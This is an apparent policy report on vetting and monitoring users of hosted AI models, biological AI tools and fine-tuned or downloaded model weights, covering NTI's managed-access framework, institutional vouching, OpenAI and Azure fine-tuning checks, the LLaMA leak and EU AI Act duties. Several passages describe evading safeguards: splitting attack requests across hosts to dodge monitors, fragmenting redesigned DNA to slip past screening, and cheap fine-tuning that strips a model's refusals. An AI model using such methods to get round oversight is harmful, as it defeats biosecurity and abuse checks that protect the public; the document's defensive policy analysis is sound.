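Suppose a company opens an investigation when it receives 100 near-identical requests. An attacker who sends all 300 requests to one company will be investigated. But Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 as available on its own platform, Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry. If the attacker sends 75 requests through each, no company investigates, and the chance of success is still about 95%. These figures are invented, and real monitors look at more than a count. Even so, the hosts could collectively miss an attack even if each one monitored its own traffic properly.

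### What hosts tell developers

The hosts' documents describe a few ways for information to cross this gap. An older version of AWS's abuse-detection page said that Amazon might compile classifier metrics and share them with developers. These metrics come from software that labels content with a type of harm and a level of confidence, so sharing them could warn a developer about a pattern of harmful content without revealing anyone's prompts. The newer version rules out sharing stored prompts and answers but doesn't mention the metrics, so it's unclear whether developers still receive them.

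Amazon does pass on customer details for other purposes. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes terms for models from the French developer Mistral that let AWS give Mistral account and usage information, though not content, for business analytics and support. A host that can share account details for those purposes could presumably share similar details about a suspended customer. Anthropic's Bedrock terms, dated August 2025, require customers to cooperate with its reasonable requests to verify their identity and use, but Anthropic can only make such a request if it knows which customer to ask.

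Google's terms go furthest, requiring users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. The August version named only Google as running the automated investigation tools for Advanced AI, but the current version also names the developers. Anthropic's help page says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic's software searches the logs there, but neither company explains the arrangement, and one of the pages may be out of date.

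For models that require vetting, the developer would be well placed to combine alerts from different hosts. It already has a list of approved organisations, so each host could use this list to report a monthly count of serious alerts for each organisation. OpenAI could then see that a firm had a few alerts on Bedrock and a few more on OpenAI's own API, without reading any prompts from Bedrock.

Public models are harder to monitor because an attacker can open accounts under different names. Google's terms for Argon suggest a possible method. They mention turning logs into "anonymized shingles", which in computing usually means short overlapping pieces of text that a program can compare to find near-copies. Hosts could exchange coded shingles from refused requests and so recognise the 300 variations as one attack. The method would need careful design, because someone who guessed a confidential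 sentence could encode it and check for a match. It would also do little against an attacker who gave each host a different part of the job.

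## Biological AI tools: institutions that vouch and hosts that watch

The cloud companies can afford reviewers, lawyers and security teams, but many of the AI tools that biologists use come from university laboratories that have none of these. Biological AI tools learn from data such as protein and gene sequences to predict how a molecule will behave or to design a new one. A tool that predicts how readily a new virus spreads can guide vaccine work, but it could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

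Suppose a professor and two junior researchers build a biological AI tool. To control access and monitor use, they have to check each applicant, run the tool on their own servers, pay for the computing and read the logs. If the researcher who set this up leaves, applications may go unread. Publishing the code and model weights is much easier, and most journals and many funders expect it anyway. Once people have downloaded copies, the team can no longer check who uses the tool or monitor what they do with it.

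Developers described similar constraints to Carter and Butchello (2026) for *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published in January 2026. Smaller organisations mentioned cloud hosting fees, legal fees for licences and the staff time needed to check users. Carter and Butchello think even a simple registration process could be hard to maintain at institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. They propose common access rules and shared platforms that could apply those rules on a developer's behalf.

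### Four risk levels and a discount for APIs

The NTI framework sorts tools into four risk levels by how much they could help someone cause harm. A level 1 tool might predict whether a protein will interact with other molecules. A level 2 tool might be a general model trained on sequences from many forms of life but never validated in a laboratory. A level 3 tool might redesign a virus commonly used in gene therapy so that the virus evades existing immunity, though the tool would be unlikely to work on other viruses. A level 4 tool might be a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on how different variants behave.

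Anyone may download a full level 1 model, including its code, training data and weights. Level 2 recipients must be identifiable and legitimate. Level 3 recipients must also have a reason for needing the tool, and level 4 recipients must also have a specific project that requires it. If the developer keeps the model and offers an API with appropriate oversight, the rule for each tool above level 1 drops to that of the level below. Anyone may then use a level 2 tool, and the user of a level 4 tool needs a reason but not a specific project.

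The checks get stricter as the rules do. To confirm that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the approver checks an email address or phone number and looks for an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To accept a user's reason for seeking access, the approver also verifies the person's identity more firmly, perhaps by video call or government ID, and looks for signs of a scientific career, such as publications. For a specific project, the approver asks for grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight, or calls a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from companies that make DNA to order. For their riskiest orders, those companies often also ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer.

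Monitoring can replace part of the approval check when a model is offered through an API, because the host can still intervene after granting access. A developer that releases the full model has to get the approval decision right beforehand. An API host can count a user's queries, flag a request for designs related to a dangerous pathogen, and withhold the answer until the user explains the request. An API also helps honest researchers who lack the computers or expertise to run the model themselves.

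How good the monitoring must be depends on how many more malicious applicants the looser check admits. Let a be the share who would pass the stricter check for the full model, and b the share who pass the looser check for the API. If m is the monitor's miss rate for those admitted, the API is no riskier than releasing the full model when

b × m ≤ a, or equivalently m ≤ a/b.

With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.25, the monitor can miss at most 40% of the malicious users who get in if the combined system is to match the stricter check alone. If the monitor only counts queries and misses 80% of those users, the joint miss rate is 0.2, twice that of the stricter check. The calculation also assumes that looser rules don't attract more malicious applicants.

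Carter and Butchello give the same one-level discount whether the host merely counts queries or examines every design. They acknowledge that many oversight methods are underdeveloped and need investment. The discount would be easier to justify if a host had to test its monitoring with staged misuse and show what share it catches.

Developers also choose the risk level themselves. NTI offers a list of misuse scenarios and factors that raise the level, including new experimental data and the ability to design molecules unlike those found in nature. But the field has no established method for assigning levels, and a developer who picks level 2 instead of level 3 saves a good deal of work. An outside biosecurity expert would judge borderline cases better, but many developers have no access to one.

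### What the six case studies show

Carter and Butchello started with six interviews, each about one organisation that had introduced or considered managed access. They then interviewed 15 other people about an early version of the framework and circulated a full draft before a virtual workshop on 24 September 2025. These methods are good for finding practical obstacles, but they can't show whether the framework prevents misuse. The case studies also don't report how many applicants were refused or how many users were suspicious.

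Three of the six organisations were still designing their arrangements. A fourth, a small foundation that shares datasets, controlled access mainly so that the scientists who produced the data could publish first. It emailed usernames and API keys, mostly to people it already knew, and had felt no need for formal checks. Its experience shows that legal fees can be considerable, but offers little evidence about security.

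The remaining two were US national laboratories, which had the staff, computers and lawyers that small developers lack. One develops tools for biodefence with universities and companies. Its funders generally decide which collaborators to vet, and the laboratory vets them. The funder may best understand a programme's security needs, but the laboratory works with the collaborators and is more likely to notice a problem. Carter and Butchello don't describe what happens if the laboratory has doubts about someone the funder never asked it to vet, or how it follows up on those who receive its design tools. They do say that outsiders can use the laboratory's most sensitive systems, which combine AI models with experiments, only on site and with staff watching.

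The other laboratory built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the US population, and only federal agencies may request results. An agency describes a scenario, and the laboratory's scientists run it and explain the results in briefings. The agency never operates the model, so a scientist sees every request before running it. This is probably the closest monitoring of any case in the NTI report, but it's slow because each full run needs a lot of computing. The secrecy also limits where the group can publish.

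Few developers could copy either laboratory, so NTI recommends shared platforms, similar to the repository Shevlane suggested. Funders could pay for the computing. Interviewees warned that a platform would be expensive to maintain and that some foreign scientists might not trust one run by the US government. A shared platform would also put approval and monitoring back in one organisation. That is probably acceptable for a three-person laboratory, since the realistic alternative is often no monitoring.

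### Universities as approvers

A second proposal makes the researcher's employer responsible for approval. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) bases it on banks' know-your-customer checks and transaction monitoring. A researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms their identity and vouches for the proposed use. The host decides which institutions to trust, and requires more of them for riskier tools. It then screens the tool's outputs for resemblance to known pathogens, and monitors use over a longer period for behaviour that doesn't fit the researcher's stated purpose. A person must review the evidence before the host suspends anyone.

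Feldman and colleagues insist that monitoring needs verified identities, and this is a reasonable criticism of NTI's rule for level 2 tools. If anyone may use such a tool through an API, the host can close a suspicious account but may not recognise the same person when they open another.

Feldman and colleagues' main precedent in biology is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. Federal law determines which agents to control and which people to bar, and the Justice Department assesses the security risk of individuals. Laboratories must register, name responsible officials and control day-to-day access. Feldman and colleagues want hosts to start their scheme voluntarily, without a new law. Universities would then do much the same work as these laboratories, but without federal risk assessments or enforcement. For the riskiest models,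 the proposal includes an option in which the government vets individual researchers and hosts still monitor them, but Feldman and colleagues expect this version to be the hardest to introduce.

Universities have some of the means to vet users, since they hire and train their researchers and many have committees that review hazardous experiments. But not every institution has such a committee, and one used to inspecting laboratories may have little experience judging requests to use software. According to *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, nobody has systematically used institutional affiliation to verify users for AI biosecurity. The paper lists shared credentials and uneven capacity for oversight among the obstacles.

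The incentive to vet is weaker. Suppose one vouched researcher in 100,000 misuses a tool and is caught, and the university loses access worth $10 million. The expected loss is $100 per researcher. A check that halved the risk would save the university $50, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that. If each misuse did $1 billion of damage to other people, the same check would be worth $5,000 to the public. These figures are invented, and universities care about more than money, but the gap is wide enough that a host shouldn't assume an institution has vetted a researcher carefully just because it signed a form.

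A harsher penalty would give universities more reason to vet users, but also more reason to hide cases they discovered themselves. Feldman and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reserving institution-wide loss of access for institutions that repeatedly vouch for problematic users or fail to deal with misconduct. A university that promptly reported its first case could therefore hope to keep its access. OpenAI's addendum offers its cyber customers no such assurance.

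Feldman and colleagues also propose that hosts share a list of the people and institutions they have cut off, so that nobody can move to another host. This would make honest mistakes much more harmful, because a researcher wrongly suspended by one host could lose access to the main tools of their field everywhere. Yet they leave appeals to each host. A shared list should at least come with a shared appeal process.

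Some hosts decide who gets access themselves. Organisations applying through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* must give the company additional information about themselves and their proposed uses. A large company can assess applicants itself, but a university laboratory that hosts one tool would benefit more from another university vouching for them, even imperfectly.

### Can a host recognise the wrong kind of research?

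Feldman and colleagues give the example of two people whose outputs both resemble viral proteins. One said they were developing influenza vaccines, so a reviewer lets them continue. The other said they were analysing mitochondrial genomes, so the mismatch leads to a closer investigation. Similar outputs get different responses because the monitor has the approval record.

The example is an easy one because the two purposes have little in common. A malicious user would do better to declare vaccine research from the start, perhaps as a real member of a vaccine group. The stated purpose would then explain away outputs that should cause concern, as the forged letters did in the worked example. Recording a more specific purpose would help, because "influenza vaccines" covers thousands of possible experiments, while "stabilising one surface protein of a named seasonal strain" gives a reviewer something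 to compare with the logs.

Screening software provides only part of the evidence. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four programs that DNA companies use to spot dangerous orders. They cut the DNA code for 5,505 sequences, mostly AI-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins, into short pieces. Two of the programs reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (DNA letters), and the other two improved after updates. Recognition declined as the pieces became less like their natural counterparts. At least three of the four programs had already flagged the redesigned sequences when whole, so the test is better evidence about whether cutting up a sequence evades screening than about whether redesigning it does.

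These programs check DNA orders, but hosts would use similar comparisons to screen a model's outputs. Wittmann and colleagues suspect that reliably judging short, heavily altered pieces would also require context such as other orders and information about the customer. This supports giving monitors the approval record, and it also means a host can't make up for a poor record with better software alone.

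Feldman and colleagues seem to have become more cautious on this point. The journal version of their paper, published in April, adds that judging whether outputs fit a declared purpose may take considerable expertise and familiarity with the researcher's work, and "is not a trivial undertaking". They suggest that the host and the institution assess repeated warnings together. Only the host can see the outputs, but it may not understand the research as the institution does.

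The host and the researcher's home institution should be able to settle most innocent cases quickly by working together. But if the researcher is guilty, the host will be consulting an institution that may lose standing for having vouched for them. The researcher's supervisor may also be a co-author, or may warn them. For serious alerts, the host could ask a biologist at another institution to review the outputs before contacting the home institution.

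Some of the software for this already exists. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a program that screens designs and monitors a whole session for suspicious combinations of requests, such as requests for pieces that could be joined together. It can also attach a signed "passport" to a design that records the screening result and the user's access tier, which could carry some of the approver's information to whoever handles the design next. The program has no approver of its own. It can connect to an outside service that confirms a user is legitimate, but a developer would still have to find one. The paper describes session monitoring as necessary but not sufficient, because new ways of disguising a request could still defeat it.

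Neither proposal does much to stop a patient insider with a real job and a plausible project. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and the risk that a hostile state could set up a front institution. They expect their scheme to work mainly against lone actors, by making misuse riskier and easier to trace.

### Microsoft, IBBIS and the files behind a *Science* paper

In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues published a paper in *Science* showing that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, to get past the screening used by DNA companies. Before publishing, they worked confidentially with partners for ten months and helped the companies fix their software. Other scientists needed the data and code to check the work, but the same files could help someone evade screening.

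According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers request the files through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. They state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert biosecurity committee reviews the request. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive data and critical software. Before receiving any data, approved users sign an agreement tailored to their request, including a promise not to disclose the material. IBBIS can declassify files once the risk has subsided, and if IBBIS had to close, another trusted organisation would take over.

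Microsoft describes no monitoring after the files leave IBBIS. Recipients use the data and code on their own computers, so the committee has no logs to read. The agreement gives IBBIS grounds to complain about a breach but no obvious way to detect one. If a recipient gave the files to a friend, for example, IBBIS would probably learn of it only if someone told it or the material turned up elsewhere.

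The committee is independent of Microsoft in some ways. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, so IBBIS doesn't have to raise money each year or approve more people to earn it. But IBBIS was also involved in the research, and Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS among the contributors. This involvement gives IBBIS valuable knowledge of the hazards and a possible interest in seeing other scientists confirm the results. Microsoft doesn't name the committee's members, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them worked on the study.

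One of NTI's unnamed case studies closely resembles this arrangement and concerns a small international organisation with a tool for redesigning sequences and with data on which ones escape screening. The organisation expected to spend staff time on every user check and to pay legal fees for data agreements. The endowment may solve this problem for IBBIS, and Microsoft hopes other projects will copy the model. Wittmann and colleagues have already reused the model for the sensitive data from their 2026 study. But most academic groups have no donor like Microsoft.

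IBBIS could add some monitoring with little effort. DNA companies are well placed to notice an attempt to build one of the redesigned proteins, but they won't know that a customer has received the restricted files. The agreement could allow IBBIS to tell them, or to confirm it when a company asks about a suspicious order. IBBIS could also plant a few harmless decoy sequences in each copy, different for each recipient, so that a leaked file could be traced to its source.

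For the most sensitive tier, IBBIS could avoid sending files at all. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends trusted research environments for hazardous biological data. Researchers would log in to a secure system, work there under continuous monitoring, and take results out only after a check. This would let IBBIS see what researchers do with the data, but running the system would require computers and staff. The paper suggests that governments pay for such environments, which seems more realistic than expecting each small nonprofit to build one.

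### Who counts as a legitimate scientist

Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. A researcher at a well-known university has an institutional email address, a list of publications and a grant number, while an equally honest researcher at a new laboratory in a poor country may have only some of these. Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised this problem repeatedly, and the scheme that relies on institutions to vouch for researchers may make it worse. The signs of trust that Feldman and colleagues suggest include a biosafety committee, US federal funding and an existing relationship with the host.

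The bias also weakens security. Affiliation is easy to check, so an approver may give it too much weight and approve a malicious applicant from a famous university while refusing a careful outsider.

Feldman and colleagues reply that an established institution could sponsor outside researchers and small companies, or a third party could vouch for small companies for a fee. Sponsorship would help people who already have well-connected collaborators. Others would need an institution that doesn't know them to risk its reputation, and a fee would be hardest on the smallest companies.

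NTI's framework lets applicants who lack the usual proof offer a reasonable explanation instead, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than software to assess these explanations. API access also helps, because its looser rules admit more people who couldn't meet the conditions for a download. Both approaches require more staff time, since flexible approval takes longer than checking an email address and looser approval leaves more for the monitor to do.

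The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, faces the problem on a global scale. It is designing an AI platform for use in outbreaks by researchers, health officials and manufacturers around the world. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, promise clear, objective criteria set in advance. Participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context, under the oversight of representative and transparent bodies. (Carter also co-wrote the NTI framework, so CEPI's plans aren't independent support for it.)

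Fixed criteria for approving access are predictable but exclude people nobody thought of when writing them. Judging each case individually is fairer to those people but slower. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its biology platform, warns that a review may take up to 30 days. CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat, so a 30-day wait would use up almost a third of that time. CEPI could avoid much of the delay by vetting laboratories in every region before an outbreak, with local scientists among the reviewers.

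Monitoring also raises a fairness problem. One of NTI's interviewees said that some scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Separating approval from monitoring could help them, because the approver would keep the names and give the monitor a coded identifier, the stated purpose and the conditions of access. The monitor could still compare outputs with the purpose, and would ask for a name only after a serious alert. This would protect scientists only if the approver and the monitor were different organisations and the approver had the right to refuse requests for names made for any other reason.

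## Fine-tuners and holders of model weights

University laboratories often publish the weights of their biological tools because they can't afford to host them. A large AI company can afford either to publish a model's weights or to host it, and the choice matters most when a recipient wants to change the model as well as use it. Suppose a pharmacy chain plans to fine-tune an existing model to answer customers' questions about medicines, using 5,000 past conversations in which its pharmacists gave good answers.

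If the chain uses a hosted service, it uploads the conversations through an API. The host can scan them, run the training, test the result and keep the new model on its own servers. The chain sends its customers' questions to the host and never holds a copy of the weights. If the model starts recommending dangerous doses, the host can search its logs for other bad answers and switch the model off the same day.

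If the chain downloads the weights, it accepts a licence and does everything else on its own computers. The developer may know the chain's name, if it collected names at download, but it doesn't see the conversations, the finished model or the customers' questions.

| Step | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the fine-tuner | Host can vet, and reconsider later | Developer can vet, but only before the download |
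| Inspect the training data | Host can scan every example | Developer sees only what the fine-tuner publishes |
| Test the finished model | Host can test before anyone uses it | Developer can test only a model it can obtain or reach |
| Record use | Host can log requests | Only whoever runs the copy can log requests |
| Stop the model spreading | Fine-tuner has no copy to pass on | Any holder can pass on a copy |
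| Withdraw the model | Host can switch it off | Developer can complain, request takedowns or sue |

Approval is the only step a developer can still fully control when it releases weights. If the recipients in the earlier worked example had downloaded weights, the joint miss rate would have been 0.3 instead of 0.1. Even that figure assumes that none of the 9,503 approved applicants gives a copy to a malicious applicant whom the approver rejected.

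Shevlane reviewed several techniques for keeping some control over a copy of a model on someone else's computer. A developer can encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, make the model so sensitive that further training ruins it, or issue a licence key that expires. These could suit a self-driving car, which can't rely on a constant internet connection. But Shevlane called the general effort to control such copies "an uphill struggle". A licence key that expires also wouldn't let the developer see what the recipient did with the model before then.

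### Hosted checks at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, so it now decides who may fine-tune mainly by past use. On 7 May 2026, according to OpenAI's retirement schedule, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded any organisation that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. These rules select active customers, who are not necessarily trustworthy.

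An eligible customer's training file must pass OpenAI's moderation system. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an academic reported that the system had rejected a file for containing too many examples that broke the usage policies. The academic was studying whether a model could classify political debate, and some examples contained crude language. An earlier version of the task had run on GPT-3.5 without trouble.

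OpenAI also runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models and monitors them after release, according to its *Safety checks*. For GPT-5 and later models, classifiers sort requests by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that customers attach a coded identifier to each of their own users, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation.

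However, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only three models that can be fine-tuned this way, all from the older GPT-4.1 family. The warning procedure that OpenAI describes in most detail therefore covers newer models than these. OpenAI's ordinary abuse logs would still cover the GPT-4.1 models.

The closure also shows how completely a host can withdraw a model. Fine-tuned versions stop working when their base model does, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. A customer that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on 5 January will have about nine days to use the result, unless it can arrange dedicated capacity. A pharmacy chain with its own copy of the weights could keep running them for years.

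Microsoft has set different eligibility rules for the OpenAI models it hosts. In a February post on the company's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) said that current customers could keep training those two models and that Microsoft's Foundry was the only place to do so. A customer's eligibility to fine-tune a model can thus depend on which company hosts it.

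Microsoft's documentation from March 2025 describes checks before and after training. Azure first scans the customer's data for categories of harm such as hate, self-harm and violence. If it finds content above a set severity level, the job fails. Azure tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. After training, Azure tests the new model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. Customers can't change the thresholds. Once a model is in use, Azure's abuse monitoring can cover its prompts and answers, unless the customer has an exemption.

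Microsoft keeps only the verdict from the second check, deployable or not deployable. This protects the customer's privacy, but a reviewer who later gets an alert can't tell whether the model passed easily or barely. That difference would be a good reason to treat two similar alerts differently. Storing a score for each category of harm would help the reviewer considerably and reveal little about the customer's data.

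### Three approvals for one model

Approvals of the fine-tuner, the training job and the finished model are separate decisions because each depends on different evidence. To approve the fine-tuner, a host needs to know who is applying and why. To approve the job, it needs to examine the data and the planned change. To approve the finished model, it needs to know how the model behaves, which nobody can observe until training ends.

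The academic with the political examples may have been a suitable fine-tuner, but the moderation system blocked the job. A training file can also pass moderation and still produce a model that fails the safety tests. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported training GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset that had previously produced an approved model. The new model failed, even with the same settings. OpenAI replied that it had released an update to prevent this, so the fault was probably in its tests. Whatever the cause, the earlier model's approval didn't guarantee that the next one would pass.

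Data screening alone can also miss harmful changes. In work summarised by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), researchers found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the user didn't intend it to. An honest customer with an ordinary-looking file can therefore end up with a less safe model, and checking the customer's identity wouldn't reveal this.

The last decision can matter a lot. Suppose, using invented figures, that honest, well-vetted customers run 10,000 training jobs, and 100 of these accidentally produce a model with seriously weakened safeguards. Data screening stops 20 of the 100. If the host then tests every finished model and catches 90% of the remaining bad ones, 8 reach users instead of 80. Stricter customer vetting would barely change either number, because none of these customers meant any harm.

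The decisions also go out of date at different rates. A host may not need to vet the pharmacy chain again until its ownership or business changes. But if the chain adds a thousand conversations, the host has a new file to scan and a new model to test. A model that passes can still be misused, for example if somebody steals the chain's key, so none of the three approvals removes the need to monitor use.

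Shevlane imagined developers vetting proposed modifications on both safety and ethical grounds. Automated checks for hate or violence are narrower, and would pass a model that politely persuades a pharmacy chain's customers to buy medicines they don't need. To catch that, someone would have to ask the chain what the model was for and compare the answer with the model's training data.

### The first LLaMA

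Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research. On 3 March, a link to the weights appeared on the message board 4chan. Anyone who followed it could download the model without applying.

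Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it continued to give researchers access. It also sent copyright takedown notices, including one to the code-sharing site GitHub about a tool for downloading the files. Such a notice can get a web page removed, but it doesn't delete existing copies. The model kept spreading through a file-sharing network in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central site to shut down.

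Approving each applicant separately would have made sense for a hosted model, because Meta could have closed the account of anyone who shared access. But Meta gave researchers the weights themselves, so one leaked copy made every later refusal almost pointless, since a rejected applicant could get the same files elsewhere. Marking each researcher's copy, as IBBIS could do with its files, might have discouraged a leak but could not have undone it.

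Meta later loosened its approval process. Starting with Llama 2 in July 2023, it offered weights to the public under a licence that also allowed most commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for separate permission. Kembery and Reed quote Meta's chief executive as saying that the company would not open-source a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible. They noted in 2024 that Meta had not explained how it would decide this.

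### Enforcing a licence after the download

A licence can forbid the recipient to use a model for fraud, sell it or remove its safeguards. But the developer can't act on a breach until it discovers one, and it has no logs to search, so it depends on what other people make public or report. A fine-tuner might upload the modified model to a public repository and name the original, describe the work in a paper, or advertise a product built on it. A customer or former employee might complain. A criminal who runs the model privately leaves none of this evidence.

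Fine-tuners who want to comply are much easier to supervise. Vicuna is a chatbot built on the first LLaMA. To comply with Meta's licence, its developers initially published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users needed the original weights to assemble the chatbot. This couldn't prevent somebody with a leaked copy of LLaMA from assembling and using it.

If the developer finds a breach, it still has to identify who is responsible and decide which legal claim to bring. The pharmacy chain accepted a contract when it downloaded the weights, but someone who got them from 4chan did not. Against that person, the developer would probably have to rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. A lawsuit may deter a large company with assets and a reputation, but it is a poor remedy against an anonymous user in another country, and it comes after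 the harm.

Kembery and Reed suggest more robust watermarks for openly released models. A watermark in a model's output could help a developer trace spam to its model, if the mark survives fine-tuning. Unless each recipient's copy has its own mark, the developer still won't know which recipient sent the spam.

### When EU law treats a fine-tuner as a provider

The European Union's AI Act gives people who modify a model some duties that don't depend on the original developer's licence. For general-purpose models, it assigns most duties to the provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. The Act doesn't specify when a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a modified model, but the European Commission addressed this on 18 July 2025.

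The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream company as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models). The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

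A common approximation for training a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose the pharmacy chain starts with a model that has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Its original training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24. The chain's 5,000 conversations average 1,000 tokens each, and the training runs through them three times, which makes 15 million tokens. That takes about 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the original amount. The chain is nowhere near being a provider under this test.

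If the fine-tuner trains all the weights, the number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, and the test is whether the fine-tuner trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The chain would need 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

The original model's training compute may be secret. If the fine-tuner can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model. A larger company might train the same 70-billion-parameter model on another trillion tokens, using 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If it knows the original model's training compute, it is well below the usual threshold. If it can't find out or estimate that figure, it is above the substitute threshold and counts as a provider.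 The original developer's secrecy can therefore give the company extra legal duties for the same work.

The Commission chose compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily, but it admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Lawyers at DLA Piper observed on Technology's Legal Edge that training an open-weight model on a modest amount of data can materially change its capabilities. Such training can also materially change a model's safeguards. A fine-tuner might need very little compute to remove a model's refusals, but the change in risk could be large.

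The European Commission could still decide that such a fine-tuner had become a provider, because the threshold is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states the rule more firmly, saying that fine-tuners become providers "specifically" when they exceed one third. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A company that wants certainty will probably rely on the one-third threshold, which the Commission acknowledged few current modifications would reach.

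When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the original provider made the modification, and it treats control of the weights as an important factor. If a host controls the weights and runs the training, the customer may not count as the modifier. This would sensibly leave the duties with a company that can inspect the model. It is less clear how the rule applies on Azure, where OpenAI developed the model, Microsoft runs the training and the customer supplies the data.

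### What the developer passes on and what the fine-tuner must do

The original developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to use it properly. This includes the intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. The developer must also keep a more detailed technical file for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

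| Duty as a model provider | Original developer | Fine-tuner who becomes a provider | Other fine-tuners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file for the AI Office | Whole model | The modification | None |
| Documentation for companies downstream | Whole model | The modification | None |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | All training data | New data only | None |
| Extra duties for systemic risk | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | The same, if the original model had systemic risk | None |

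The Commission's FAQ lists computing resources among the facts in the file for the authorities, but not among those the developer must share downstream. A fine-tuner may therefore have no right to the compute figure that determines its own legal status. The FAQ also doesn't mention any duty for a fine-tuner to tell the original developer what it changed or how people misused the result. Developers who want that information have to ask for it in a contract.

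An open-source developer can be exempt from the first two duties if its model has no systemic risk. To qualify, it must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, and its licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. A research-only licence like the first LLaMA's would not qualify, nor would one that limits the number of users, like Llama 2's. The Commission does, however, accept proportionate safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk.

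It also lets these developers verify who downloads a model, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly. If they collect personal data, they must use it only for the model's security and make no commercial gain from it. A developer can therefore keep a limited approval record and still claim the exemption. Because the licence must allow redistribution, the record covers only the people who downloaded the model directly.

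Below the threshold, it is unclear who should document the changes. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) interprets the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible, even for modifications it didn't make. The law firm sees an exception when the licensee markets the modified model under its own name. A broad exception could shift the duty to many companies that the Commission meant to spare, while a narrow one could leave developers responsible for documenting changes they have never seen in downloaded copies of their models.

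The pharmacy chain may have other duties because of the product it builds. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* advises downstream companies to check the Act's rules on banned practices, high-risk systems and transparency. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), providers of new chatbots have had to make sure since 2 August 2026 that people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. But an amending law has postponed most duties for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants with a fine-tuned model, until 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in products until August 2028.

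### Who can inspect

The AI Office can request documents from a model's provider, run its own evaluations, and ask for changes or a recall from the market. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain information for them, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

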